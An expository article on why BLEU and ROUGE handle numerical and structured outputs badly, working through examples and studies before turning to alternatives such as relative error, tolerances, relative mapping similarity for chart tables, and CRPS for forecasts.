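# Why BLEU and ROUGE fail on structured and numerical outputs, and what replaces them

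## What BLEU and ROUGE measure

BLEU and ROUGE are automatic measures of the quality of machine-written text. They count the words and phrases that the text shares with a good version written in advance by a person. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002 as a quick substitute for human judges of machine translation. In 2004, Lin applied the same idea to summaries with ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation).

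BLEU and ROUGE appealed to researchers because they took less time than human evaluation. Human evaluation of a translation system could take months, and Lin estimated that a simple manual evaluation of summaries on the scale of one research conference would take more than 3,000 hours of work. According to *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), a short history of how researchers evaluate generated text, the two measures had become standard in their fields by about 2010. They remain standard. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, extracted the evaluation methods of 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found BLEU in 81.5 percent of those on machine translation. They also checked by hand 183 places where a paper reported an automatic metric, and found that the paper stated which quality the metric was meant to measure in at most 36 percent of them.

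Language models now fill in records in JSON (a text format for named fields and their values), write database queries, report quarterly figures and list the steps for assembling a shelf. In such outputs, one wrong token can ruin the whole output, and a correct answer may share few tokens with the expected one. This is a problem for BLEU and ROUGE because of how they are calculated.

BLEU and ROUGE compare a candidate, the text being evaluated, with a reference, which is a correct or human-written text. A token is a word, a number or a punctuation mark. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "rose 12 percent" is a trigram (3-gram) and contains two bigrams (2-grams).

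### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, which here means the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A candidate can inflate this score by repeating a common word. In an example from Papineni et al., the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so precision is 7/7. To prevent this, BLEU clips the counts, so each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision drops to 2/7.

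The calculation covers a whole test corpus at once. For each n, the program adds up the clipped matches in all candidate sentences and divides by the number of n-grams in all candidate sentences:

pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches in the corpus) / (candidate n-grams in the corpus)

BLEU calculates one precision for each n-gram length from 1 to 4, using counts pooled across all the sentences instead of scoring each sentence separately. Single words mostly test whether the translation has the right content, and longer n-grams test whether it reads fluently. Precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single words. BLEU therefore uses the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four precisions.

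Precision alone has a loophole, since a very short candidate can be all matches. The candidate "of the" scores 2/2 on words and 1/1 on bigrams against a reference of sixteen words. The usual remedy would be recall, the share of required items that the candidate contains. Papineni and colleagues rejected it because BLEU allows several references for each sentence. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate with the best recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". They settled for a penalty on length. Let c be the total length of the candidates and r the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Then:

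BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. It means little in isolation. In the original experiments, a human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four on the same set of about 500 sentences.

### ROUGE

ROUGE-N turns the fraction round. It is the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains, and so a recall:

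ROUGE-N = (matching n-grams) / (n-grams in the reference)

Recall suits summaries, where the worry is that something important is missing, but it has the opposite loophole: a "summary" that copies out the entire source document will contain nearly everything. For that reason evaluators often combine the two fractions in F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.1, F1 is only 0.18.

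ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of n-grams of a fixed length. This is the longest list of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing by the length of the candidate gives precision, and the two combine as before. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5. The second still gets half the maximum score, although it reverses who killed whom.

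The original package also includes a variant that gives extra weight to unbroken runs of matching words and one that counts matching pairs of words, allowing gaps between them. Any ROUGE variant can be reported as recall, precision or F1, so "ROUGE score" alone is ambiguous. The ROUGE figures below are F1.

### One wrong digit

Suppose the reference is "Net revenue rose 12 percent to 340 million dollars ." (ten tokens, counting the full stop), and the candidate is identical except that it has 341 instead of 340.

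| n | n-grams in the candidate | n-grams containing 341 | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9/10 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7/9 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5/8 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3/7 |

The product of the four precisions is 0.1875, and its fourth root is 0.658. Both texts have ten tokens, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is 0.658. Nine of the ten tokens match in the right order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.9.

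Is 0.658 a lot or a little? Other candidates for the same reference give a sense of scale.

| Candidate | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue rose 12 percent to 341 million dollars . | No, by 0.3 percent | 0.658 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Net revenue rose 12 percent to 900 million dollars . | No | 0.658 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Net revenue fell 12 percent to 340 million dollars . | No | 0.707 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
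| Gross revenue rose 12 percent to 340 million dollars . | No | 0.880 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Net revenue rose 340 percent to 12 million dollars . | No | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Net revenue rose 12 percent . | Yes, but incomplete | 0.408 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Net sales grew 12 % to $ 340 m . | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The order is close to the reverse of what an accountant would want. A figure off by 0.3 percent costs exactly as much as one off by 165 percent, because a token either matches or does not. Turning a rise into a fall costs less than either. "Gross" for "Net" is cheapest of all, for no better reason than its place in the sentence: the first token belongs to one n-gram of each length, while a token in the middle belongs to as many as four. The one complete and true candidate comes last. It shares no bigram with the reference, so three of its four precisions are zero and the geometric mean is zero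 as well. (Smoothed versions of BLEU for single sentences replace such zeros with small positive numbers.)

The same error barely lowers BLEU in a larger test. If 99 of 100 sentences of this length are perfect and one has 341 instead of 340, the pooled precisions are 999/1000, 898/900, 797/800 and 696/700, and BLEU is 0.997. The score would be the same if the wrong figure were 900.

### The assumptions behind the score

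BLEU behaves this way because its formula rests on assumptions that the original paper states openly and that were reasonable for translating news stories.

BLEU's central assumption is that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. Reiter argues that this no longer works well even for open-ended prose, because language models can now write better than the people who supplied the references. When the output is a figure, the reference value is exactly right, but shared wording is a poor measure of how close an answer is to it. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) illustrate this in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* with the Apollo 11 mission. One candidate summary copies the phrasing of the reference but has the astronauts land on Mars and collect Martian samples. Another is correct but uses its own words, with "moon rocks" for "lunar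 samples". They point out that the Mars version would get the higher ROUGE score.

BLEU also gives a matching n-gram the same credit wherever it appears in the sentence. This makes sense for translation, because translators move clauses freely. Longer n-grams capture some word order, but only within spans of up to four tokens. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) observe in *BERTScore* that swapping cause and effect, "B because A" for "A because B", lowers BLEU only slightly when A and B are long phrases, since almost all the n-grams inside them stay the same. In a record, a value's meaning depends on its position. The candidate with 12 and 340 exchanged contains every token of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is perfect even though both of its statements are false.

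The assumption that matters most for structured output is in a footnote of the 2002 paper. BLEU need only agree with human judgement when averaged over a test corpus, and Papineni and colleagues expected it to be unreliable on individual sentences. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia", even though its phrase is fine. They reasoned that over many sentences and several translators, such errors affect all systems about equally and cancel out when the systems are compared.

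Averaging scores over a corpus doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a single invoice or dosage is right. There is also little reason to expect wrong figures to average out, because some systems garble numbers more than others, whereas unlucky phrasing affects good and bad systems alike. BLEU might still rank systems correctly over thousands of records, even though it doesn't check the values, if systems with more matching tokens also get more values right. Whether they do is an empirical question.

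### How researchers validate a metric

Researchers usually test a metric by measuring how well its scores correlate with human judgments. They collect outputs from several systems and have people rate them or mark and count their errors. Pearson's coefficient measures how nearly the metric's scores and the human scores lie on a straight line, while Kendall's τ measures how often they put a pair of outputs in the same order. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no correlation. The correlation can be computed at the system level, using each system's average score, or at the text level, using the scores of individual outputs, and a metric can do well at one level and badly at the other.

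BLEU's original validation was at the system level. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated 250 pairs of a Chinese sentence and its English translation on a scale from 1 to 5. The translations came from three commercial programs and two people. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. Each correlation rests on only five points, and the two human translators had much higher BLEU scores (0.19 and 0.26) than the three programs (0.05 to 0.09). Such a wide gap makes a high correlation easy to get, although BLEU also ranked the two closest programs correctly.

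Lin had more data, with human scores for up to 18 systems at a time from summarisation contests held from 2001 to 2003. On 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference, ROUGE-2 correlated with those scores at 0.84 for 2001 and 0.99 for 2002. Correlations for summaries of several documents were lower and less stable. The human scores measured coverage, or how much of the reference summary's content the candidate expressed, so they are weak evidence on whether ROUGE scores distinguish correct figures from incorrect ones.

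A perturbation test inserts a known error into a correct output and measures how far the score moves. The table of revenue sentences above is a very small example. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale with PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Such tests need no human ratings, and they show which kinds of error a metric misses. A correlation with human ratings can hide this, because a metric that ignores numbers may still correlate well if few outputs in the sample contain a wrong number. The weakness of perturbation tests is that the inserted errors may not be the ones that real systems make.

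### The evidence on BLEU

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) is the most systematic study of how BLEU correlates with human evaluation. Its method comes from medicine, where researchers test whether a convenient measurement, such as viral load, predicts what patients care about. Reiter searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers by fixed criteria and found 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation in 34 papers. The review follows a scale for medical evidence, counting 0.85 and above as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as low or negative.

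The correlations were mostly medium or high only for machine translation at the system level. They were poor for individual translated texts and, at both levels, for natural language generation, which includes writing reports from data. Reiter concluded that BLEU is suitable for its original purpose of diagnosing translation systems during development, but that the evidence does not support using it outside translation, for individual texts, or as the main proof in a scientific paper.

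Even the favourable results vary widely. In the annual WMT translation contests from 2007 to 2016, the correlation for news ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German to English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. A correlation that varies this much for the same language pair and the same kind of text is hard to predict for a new task. Only one paper in the review compared system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task using the output, and all its correlations were low or negative.

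Studies of newer translation systems have found similar results, at least for difficult material. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) uses *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel full of cultural allusions. BLEU's ranking of eight models had almost no relation to the human ranking (τ below 0.1), and all four metrics in the study were extremely weak on individual samples. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that BLEU was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto and moderately good in the other direction. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which examines English translations of the ancient physician Galen, gives the clearest example for single texts. Three translations with near-perfect human ratings had BLEU scores of 0.09, 0.14 and 0.18.

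In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models to answer questions from French plant descriptions. This task is closer to structured output, because each question asks for one trait of a plant. A biodiversity expert rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy and four other qualities. The accuracy ratings correlated at about 0.22 with BLEU and 0.29 with ROUGE-L. Asked for the colour of the hairs under the leaflets, the model replied that the underside "is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs". The reference was "The hairs are white." The expert gave the answer full marks, but its BLEU score was 1.7 out of 100. Another answer, a list of organs that left out the peduncle (the flower stalk), had a BLEU score of 50.6.

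These correlations deserve some caution. Only one expert rated the answers, so we don't know how closely a second would have agreed. The average accuracy was 4.74 out of 5, and when almost every answer is right, the lack of variation by itself lowers the correlation for any metric. The printed examples show good answers getting scores that are too low. Nainia and colleagues also warn that false answers can get high scores, which the Mars example illustrates better than their own cases do.

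A metric with a correlation of that size can still save some human annotation, as long as its score isn't treated as the final judgment. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) estimates how much. Its method combines a small set of human ratings with a large set of automatic scores, using the human ratings to correct the metric's bias. The share of human annotation saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences when two systems answer the same inputs. A correlation of 0.3 therefore saves about 9 percent.

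### Embedding-based metrics

An obvious fix is to compare texts by meaning instead of requiring identical tokens. Embedding-based metrics do this with embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent words in context. Words with similar meanings get similar lists. BERTScore (Zhang and colleagues) pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token of the candidate and averages the similarities to get recall. It does the same from the candidate's side to get precision, then combines the two as F1. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) learns from human ratings. Its network encodes the source text, the candidate and the reference, and predicts the score a human judge would give. Both metrics handle paraphrase much better than BLEU and ROUGE, and in the Esperanto study COMET was one of the two metrics that agreed best with people. But similarity of meaning is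 a loose test for numbers, since 340 and 341 occur in much the same contexts, and COMET in particular reacts weakly to wrong numbers. In the botanical study, BERTScore's correlation with accuracy was only 0.32. In the Galen study, human-rated quality was 56.7 points lower for the disastrous passages than for the good ones, but the COMET score was only 4.8 percent lower.

Softer matching therefore helps with wording but leaves other properties out of the score. It does not measure numerical magnitude, as in the example of 341 and 900. Nor does it measure accuracy to the source data, because BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore compare one text with another and do not use the table the figures came from. A count of shared tokens does not capture which value belongs to which field, spatial relations, or the order of steps. For example, sewing instructions with their steps shuffled still contain all their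 words. BLEU also cannot assess how code and database queries behave when run, which is the property that matters for them, as Rudd and colleagues note. Logical consistency is missing too, so a report whose items no longer add up to its stated total may differ from a consistent one by a single token.

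## Scoring numbers by the size of the error

In the revenue example, where the correct figure was 340 million, BLEU and ROUGE penalised 900 million and 341 million equally. The penalty also shrinks as a text gets longer, just as it does in a larger test corpus. If a 300-token report matches its reference except for one number in the middle, the four n-gram precisions are 299/300, 297/299, 295/298 and 293/297, and BLEU is 0.992. Anyone who saw that score would think the report was nearly perfect, but the wrong number might be the only one a reader needed.

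Correct figures lose points when their format changes. The table below compares five versions of the reference. Four change only the amount, and the fifth is a correct rewording that shares no trigram with the reference.

| Candidate | BLEU | Error in the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue rose 12 percent to 340 billion dollars . | 0.707 | 99,900% |
| Net revenue rose 12 percent to 341 million dollars . | 0.658 | 0.3% |
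| Net revenue rose 12 percent to 900 million dollars . | 0.658 | 165% |
| Net revenue rose 12 percent to 0.34 billion dollars . | 0.581 | 0 |
| Revenue grew 12 % to $ 340 million . | 0 | 0 |

The amount that is a thousand times too large has the highest score, and the two correct amounts have the lowest.

Developers report overlap scores for numerical text even when they know about the problem. *FUTURAL* (Popovici and Dobre, 2024) describes a system that turns weather data into short written forecasts for people in rural areas. Popovici and Dobre fine-tuned Llama 2 on 44,550 pairs of weather data and forecast text, and tested it on 500 more. The data covered temperature, wind, rain and cloud for every three hours of the day. ROUGE-1 was 0.69 and ROUGE-L 0.68. BLEURT, a neural metric that predicts the quality of a text, averaged 0.64. Popovici and Dobre concede that ROUGE is not always the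 best measure, because small changes in temperature can change the forecast, and that BLEURT may overlook such changes too.

Human evaluators also compared the forecasts with the data. They gave 1 for a forecast that was almost or completely right, 0.5 for one with the right trend but small discrepancies, and 0 for an inaccurate one. The average was 0.82, so between 18 and 36 percent of the ratings were below full marks. The ROUGE scores don't show which forecasts got the lower ratings, or whether they were wrong by one degree or by ten.

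### Do embedding-based metrics notice wrong numbers?

Embedding-based metrics penalize wrong numbers, but only weakly. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that BERTScore gives "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" a similarity of 0.97 to the same sentence with 20%. BERTScore can also give a larger error a higher score. "Revenue increased by 4%" scores 0.964 against a version with 3.56% and 0.976 against a version with 40%.

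BERTScore compares tokens without using the values of the numbers they represent. Its tokenizer splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", but keeps 4 and 40 as single tokens. The network gives 4 and 40 similar representations, so BERTScore treats them as a good match.

To measure how often this matters, Huang and colleagues took sentences from company filings, financial news and social media and made up to nine variants of each by changing one number. The easiest test checked whether BERTScore ranked the variant with the closest number above the one with the most distant. It did 92 percent of the time when the numbers changed at random, and 83 percent when they changed by rules such as shifting a date or editing the last digit. When the test covered the ranking of all the variants of a sentence, Kendall's τ was 0.54 for random changes and 0.34 for rule-based ones. When it compared changes in two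 different sentences, accuracy was 67 percent for random changes and 48 percent for rule-based ones, where guessing would give 50. BERTScore did no better using a version of its network with extra training on financial documents.

Huang and colleagues conclude that BERTScore largely ignores magnitude. That is a little too strong, since 92 percent is far above chance. If only the number changes, the score usually moves in the right direction. The test across sentences is also debatable because it ranks changes by the raw difference between the numerals, so a change from 1,000 to 1,100 dollars counts as larger than a change from 2 to 20 dollars. A metric might reasonably rank those two the other way round. The more serious problem in practice is that the score changes so little. Real outputs differ in wording as well as in numbers, and a harmless paraphrase can easily lower the score by more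 than 0.03.

Metrics designed for translation have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) had two translation experts insert single errors into correct Greek translations of English sentences, then checked whether each metric scored the correct version higher. They tested five general-purpose embedding models and COMETKiwi, a 2022 relative of COMET that compares a translation with its source instead of a reference.

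COMETKiwi was the best overall, ranking 94.5 percent of 1,850 pairs correctly, but its accuracy was only 89.3 percent on numbers and 72 percent on dates and times. All five embedding models reached at least 96.7 percent on numbers and 93.3 percent on dates and times. A wrong number lowered COMETKiwi's score by only 0.015 on average and a wrong date by 0.003, compared with 0.113 for a wrong name. The embedding models were less accurate on units and currencies, at 76 to 86 percent, though that category had only 50 examples. Kalogeros and colleagues did not test newer learned metrics such as MetricX. Their test also records only whether the score falls when a number is wrong, not whether it falls further when the error is larger.

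### Choosing translations by a metric

A penalty that is too small does the most damage when a program uses the metric to choose between outputs. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this effect to look for blind spots in COMET. Their translation model produced 100 translations of each sentence. The program then scored each translation with a metric, using the others as references, and kept the one with the highest average score. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, is based on the idea that the translation most similar to the rest is the least likely to be badly wrong.

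If the metric barely penalises wrong numbers, a version with typical wording and a wrong number can be chosen even when most of the 100 versions have the right number. This happened repeatedly with COMET. In one German sentence, a musician leaves a band in 1970, but the version chosen with COMET has 1980.

Amrhein and Sennrich ran the method on about 2,000 news sentences, half in each direction between German and English. They checked every apparent mismatch by hand, because a program that looks for identical digits will flag "15:00" as a wrong translation of "3 pm". When the method used BLEU to choose translations, 4.4 percent of the numbers were wrong. The figure was 4.6 percent with chrF++, an overlap metric that counts shared sequences of characters as well as words, 7.2 percent with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6 percent with the 2021 version. BLEU did better here than metrics that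 agree far more closely with human judges, because it penalizes a wrong digit as much as any other mismatched token.

Amrhein and Sennrich confirmed the weakness with a perturbation test. They added, removed or replaced a digit in a correct translation, or replaced a whole number, and measured how far the 2020 COMET score fell. For comparison, they made the same changes to letters in random nouns. The score fell by an average of 0.037 for numbers and 0.232 for nouns. Two good human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so the penalty for a wrong number was about a third of the ordinary variation between correct translations. Using human references instead of the 100 samples made the penalties larger, but the penalty for nouns was still about five times the penalty for numbers.

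Both versions of COMET are now several years old. The study also found fewer wrong numbers when the translation model searched for its most probable output, as most systems did at the time, than when the output was picked from random samples using any of the metrics. But training or selecting models by a metric's score will still favour whatever errors the metric misses.

### Retraining and combining metrics

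COMET may have reacted weakly to wrong numbers because it had seen too few of them in training. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore added about 61,000 examples with inserted errors in numbers and names to the original 640,000 and lowered the human scores of the altered translations. When they lowered the scores the most, COMET reacted more strongly to several kinds of number error than to errors in nouns. It still reacted weakly to a replaced digit, the most common number error that doesn't look odd.

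Retraining the metric also improved the translations chosen with it, but only to a limited extent. Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in the source with those in the chosen translation and found that the F1 score for their overlap, averaged over both directions, rose from 89.7 to 91.4 percent. BLEU scored 92.6 and chrF++ 92.3. They suspect, but did not test directly, that the large language network inside COMET learned very similar representations for different numbers during its original training, and that a little extra training can't easily separate them.

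Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, combined both kinds of metric to try to get the benefits of each. The simplest method was a weighted average of BLEU, chrF (a variant of chrF++ without whole words) and COMET, with 93 percent of the weight on COMET. Another method fed the BLEU and chrF scores into COMET's network as extra inputs. The most detailed method aligned the candidate with the reference and marked each token as matching or not matching before the text went into the network.

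They tested the combinations on DEMETR, a collection of 31,000 English examples with one inserted error each. The score is the number of correctly ranked pairs minus the number of incorrectly ranked ones, divided by the total. Plain COMET scored 0.875, the weighted average 0.903 and the version with marked tokens 0.924. On ACES, a broader collection covering 68 kinds of translation problem, marking the tokens made almost no difference (0.198 against 0.196). The weighted average reached 0.238, and a version retrained on artificial errors in names and numbers scored highest, at 0.263.

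Combining metrics helps, but the best method depends on the errors in the test. Glushkova and colleagues did not report separate results for numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from numbers. None of the combinations accounts for the size of an error either, because each token is marked only as matching or not matching. The wrong values 341 and 900 therefore get the same mark.

Another reason to keep an overlap metric alongside a neural one is to catch malformed output. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recommends BLEU or chrF for this check, after finding that COMET gave empty German translations an average score of 0.335. To measure how far 341 is from 340, though, a program has to subtract one from the other.

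### Comparing the quantities directly

Subtraction is easy once the program has two comparable numbers. Most of the work, and most of the mistakes, come before that.

The program first has to find the numbers. A simple pattern search finds digits but misses "fifteen", and it may read a date as three separate figures. The evaluation of *ChartAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions about charts, therefore standardises each answer before scoring it, so that "seven" becomes 7. The few remaining mistakes came from long answers with several values, where it was unclear which number was the final answer.

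Next, the program has to convert the numbers to the same format. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, gives the example of 123.456, which is a little over 123 in English but more than 123 thousand in German, because German uses the dot to separate thousands. Kaye gave each translated number, date or time up to two points, one for the right value and one for the right local format. Separate points are useful because a wrong format may only look odd, while a wrong value misinforms the reader. Value and format can be hard to separate in dates. Kaye's program accepted both British and American order, so it could read 3/7/1986 as either 3 July or 7 March and couldn't catch a translation that swapped the day and the month.

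Large units need conversion too, so "340 million" and "0.34 billion" should both become 340,000,000 before any comparison. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on translation between Chinese and English and found error rates as high as 20 percent for numbers with units such as "million" and "billion".

Physical units can be even more misleading, because the numeral may be right when the quantity is wrong. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a Danish version of a law question in which a plot of 200 acres later becomes 200 hectares. A comparison that ignores units would find a perfect match, but 200 hectares is about two and a half times as large as 200 acres. In a Danish version of a school mathematics problem, 2 miles became 3 km. The numerals differ by 50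 percent, but 2 miles is 3.22 km, so the distance is only 7 percent too short.

The third task is alignment, which means deciding which candidate number to compare with which reference number. The revenue sentence contains a growth rate and an amount, which the program can tell apart by their units because one is a percentage and the other is in dollars. If a sentence gives revenue for three regions, the program also needs the name of each quantity. Pairing numbers by order or size alone can miss correct figures attached to the wrong region. A number with no match should count as missing or added, because treating the absent number as zero would invent an error that the text doesn't contain.

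After these steps, the program can calculate the error. If y is the reference value and ŷ the candidate's value, then:

Absolute error = |y − ŷ|

Relative error = |y − ŷ| / |y|

If the reference is 340 million dollars, an output of 341 million has an absolute error of 1 million dollars and a relative error of 0.3 percent. For an output of 900 million, the errors are 560 million dollars and 165 percent. The absolute error is easy to interpret because it keeps the unit. The relative error is unitless and allows comparisons between quantities of different sizes, but it can exaggerate minor errors when the reference is small.

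### Tolerances

Many evaluations turn the error into a simple right or wrong by setting a tolerance. Research on chart question answering commonly uses 5 percent. The measure is called relaxed accuracy, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) gives the formula as follows:

Relaxed accuracy = 1 if |y − ŷ| / max(|y|, 10⁻⁸) ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0

With a reference of 340, every answer from 323 to 357 counts as correct. This tolerance makes sense when the answer is the height of an unlabeled bar, which a careful person would also have to estimate, but it makes less sense when the chart has "340" printed above the bar. *EvoChart* (2024) therefore requires exact answers to questions about printed values and allows an error of 5 percent on questions about values that a reader has to estimate.

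The 5 percent tolerance is a convention, so it is worth checking whether a result depends on it. *ChartAgent* compared systems at tolerances of 0.1, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 percent. All the systems scored higher as the tolerance widened, and the paper's own system came first every time. If the order had changed, a single tolerance would have hidden that one system made many small errors and another made a few large ones.

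Years are the best-known case where a relative tolerance fails. *EvoChart* points out that the usual 5 percent rule accepts 1995 when the correct answer is 2008. Five percent of 2008 is about 100, so any year from 1908 to 2108 would pass. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a set of harder chart questions, therefore requires an exact match for years, and *SketchVL* (2026) instructs the language model that judges answers to do the same. An exact match can be too strict for historical events with uncertain dates. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) allows an error of one year for dates and 10 percent for other numbers.

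Identifiers look like numbers but have no magnitude. Invoice numbers 48213 and 48214 differ by 0.002 percent but may belong to different customers. The only sensible test for invoice numbers, phone numbers, postcodes and product codes is an exact match after removing spaces and punctuation.

Relative error also works poorly near zero. If growth was 0.1 percent and the candidate has 0.2 percent, the relative error is 100 percent, although the two figures are only a tenth of a percentage point apart. If growth was 40 percent and the candidate has 41.9 percent, the answer passes, even though the gap is 19 times as wide. When the correct value is exactly zero, relative error is undefined. The 10⁻⁸ in the formula above prevents a division by zero, but an answer has to be within 0.0000000005 of zero to pass. An absolute tolerance, such as half a percentage point, is more sensible for quantities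 that are often close to zero.

### Data read from charts

When a model converts a whole chart into a table, the evaluation has to handle many numbers at once. It also has to handle missing rows and labels in a different order. An early measure, relative number set similarity (RNSS), ignores the labels and compares only the numbers. It calculates the relative error for every possible pair of candidate and reference numbers, counting any error above 100 percent as 100 percent. It then pairs the numbers up so that the total error is as small as possible. If the candidate has N numbers and the reference has M, then:

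RNSS = 1 − (total error of the matched pairs) / max(N, M)

Suppose a chart shows revenue of 300 in 2024 and 340 in 2025, and the model's table swaps the two values. RNSS is still a perfect 1 because both numbers are present.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *DePlot*, proposed relative mapping similarity (RMS) to fix this. RMS treats each cell as a value with a label made from its row and column headings. It first matches cells by their labels, using the number of character edits needed to turn one label into the other as a fraction of the label's length. Each matched pair then gets a similarity:

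Similarity = (1 − label distance) × (1 − relative error)

Both distances have a cut-off, above which the pair gets no credit. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) uses 0.5 for labels and 0.1 for numbers. The sum of the similarities divided by N is the precision, the sum divided by M is the recall, and the final score is their F1. (The formulas printed in *DePlot* subtract these fractions from 1, which would give a perfect table a score of 0, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.)

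If the two revenue figures are swapped, each value is off by more than 10 percent, so RMS is 0. If the model instead outputs 350 instead of 340, the two similarities are 1 and 0.971, and RMS is 0.985. The order of rows and columns doesn't affect the score. The program also scores the transposed table and keeps the higher of the two scores.

Liu and colleagues compared RMS and RNSS with human judgment on 50 tables. Six researchers rated each table from 1 to 5 on whether rows or columns were missing or added, whether the labels were right, and whether the numbers were close and in the right place. RMS had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average rating, and RNSS had 0.46. Part of this gap was expected, because the researchers also judged labels, which RNSS leaves out by design. The gap was smaller for rank correlation, which was 0.96 for RMS and 0.84 for RNSS.

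RMS can be too strict about labels. *SIMPLOT* (2024) gives the example of a table in which a column's name differs from the reference but the values answer every question correctly. RMS lowers the score of each cell in that column. *SIMPLOT* therefore uses labels to match the cells and then scores only the values.

Because RMS uses relative error, it can also score mistakes of the same size differently. *Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (Song, Efat and Tavanapong, 2026) gives an example in which a model misses two points on the same chart by 200 each. The relative error is 0.33 for the lower point and 0.02 for the higher one, although the two mistakes look identical on the chart. Song and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute error by the distance between the small marks on the vertical axis, which they estimate as a fifth of the distance between the labelled marks. Both errors then come out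 as 0.5. This measure also works near zero, because the divisor depends on the scale of the chart and not on the value.

The same idea works outside charts if someone can say how large an error would matter. For a weather forecast, the scorer might divide temperature errors by 2 degrees and rainfall errors by 5 millimetres, which puts both on a common scale. If the raw errors were added instead, the quantity with the largest numbers would dominate the total.

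A few very large errors can also distort an average. Song and colleagues tested six models on charts with values of up to 16 digits. GPT-4o's average error was 13.5 axis marks on charts with 14-digit values and 13.6 on charts with 16-digit values, but 62,844 on charts with 15-digit values. That jump probably reflects a few absurdly large values rather than a special difficulty with 15 digits. Capping each error at one mark prevents this, but then an answer that is off by slightly more than one mark scores the same as one that is off by thousands. Reporting the median error together with the share of values outside the tolerance gives a clearer picture than either the capped or the uncapped average.

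*VisCodeBench* (2026) applies the same kind of matching to code that draws charts. It extracts the plotted points from the candidate and the reference and finds the best assignment between points, between data series and between the panels of a figure. Two experts rated how closely the data matched in 200 pairs of charts, and both experts' ratings correlated positively with the score. The experts saw only the images, as a reader would. The score is computed from the extracted data, so it also reflects a single misplaced point that they might miss in a crowded scatter plot.

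### Forecasts with several possible values

All of these measures assume that the candidate gives one value for each quantity, but a forecast often gives several. Weather services run their models many times with slightly different starting conditions, and a language model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Scoring only the error of the average would ignore how widely the values vary.

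The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses all the samples:

CRPS = E|X − y| − 0.5 × E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual outcome, X and X′ are independent samples from the forecast, and E stands for the average. The first term is the average distance between a sample and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two samples. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

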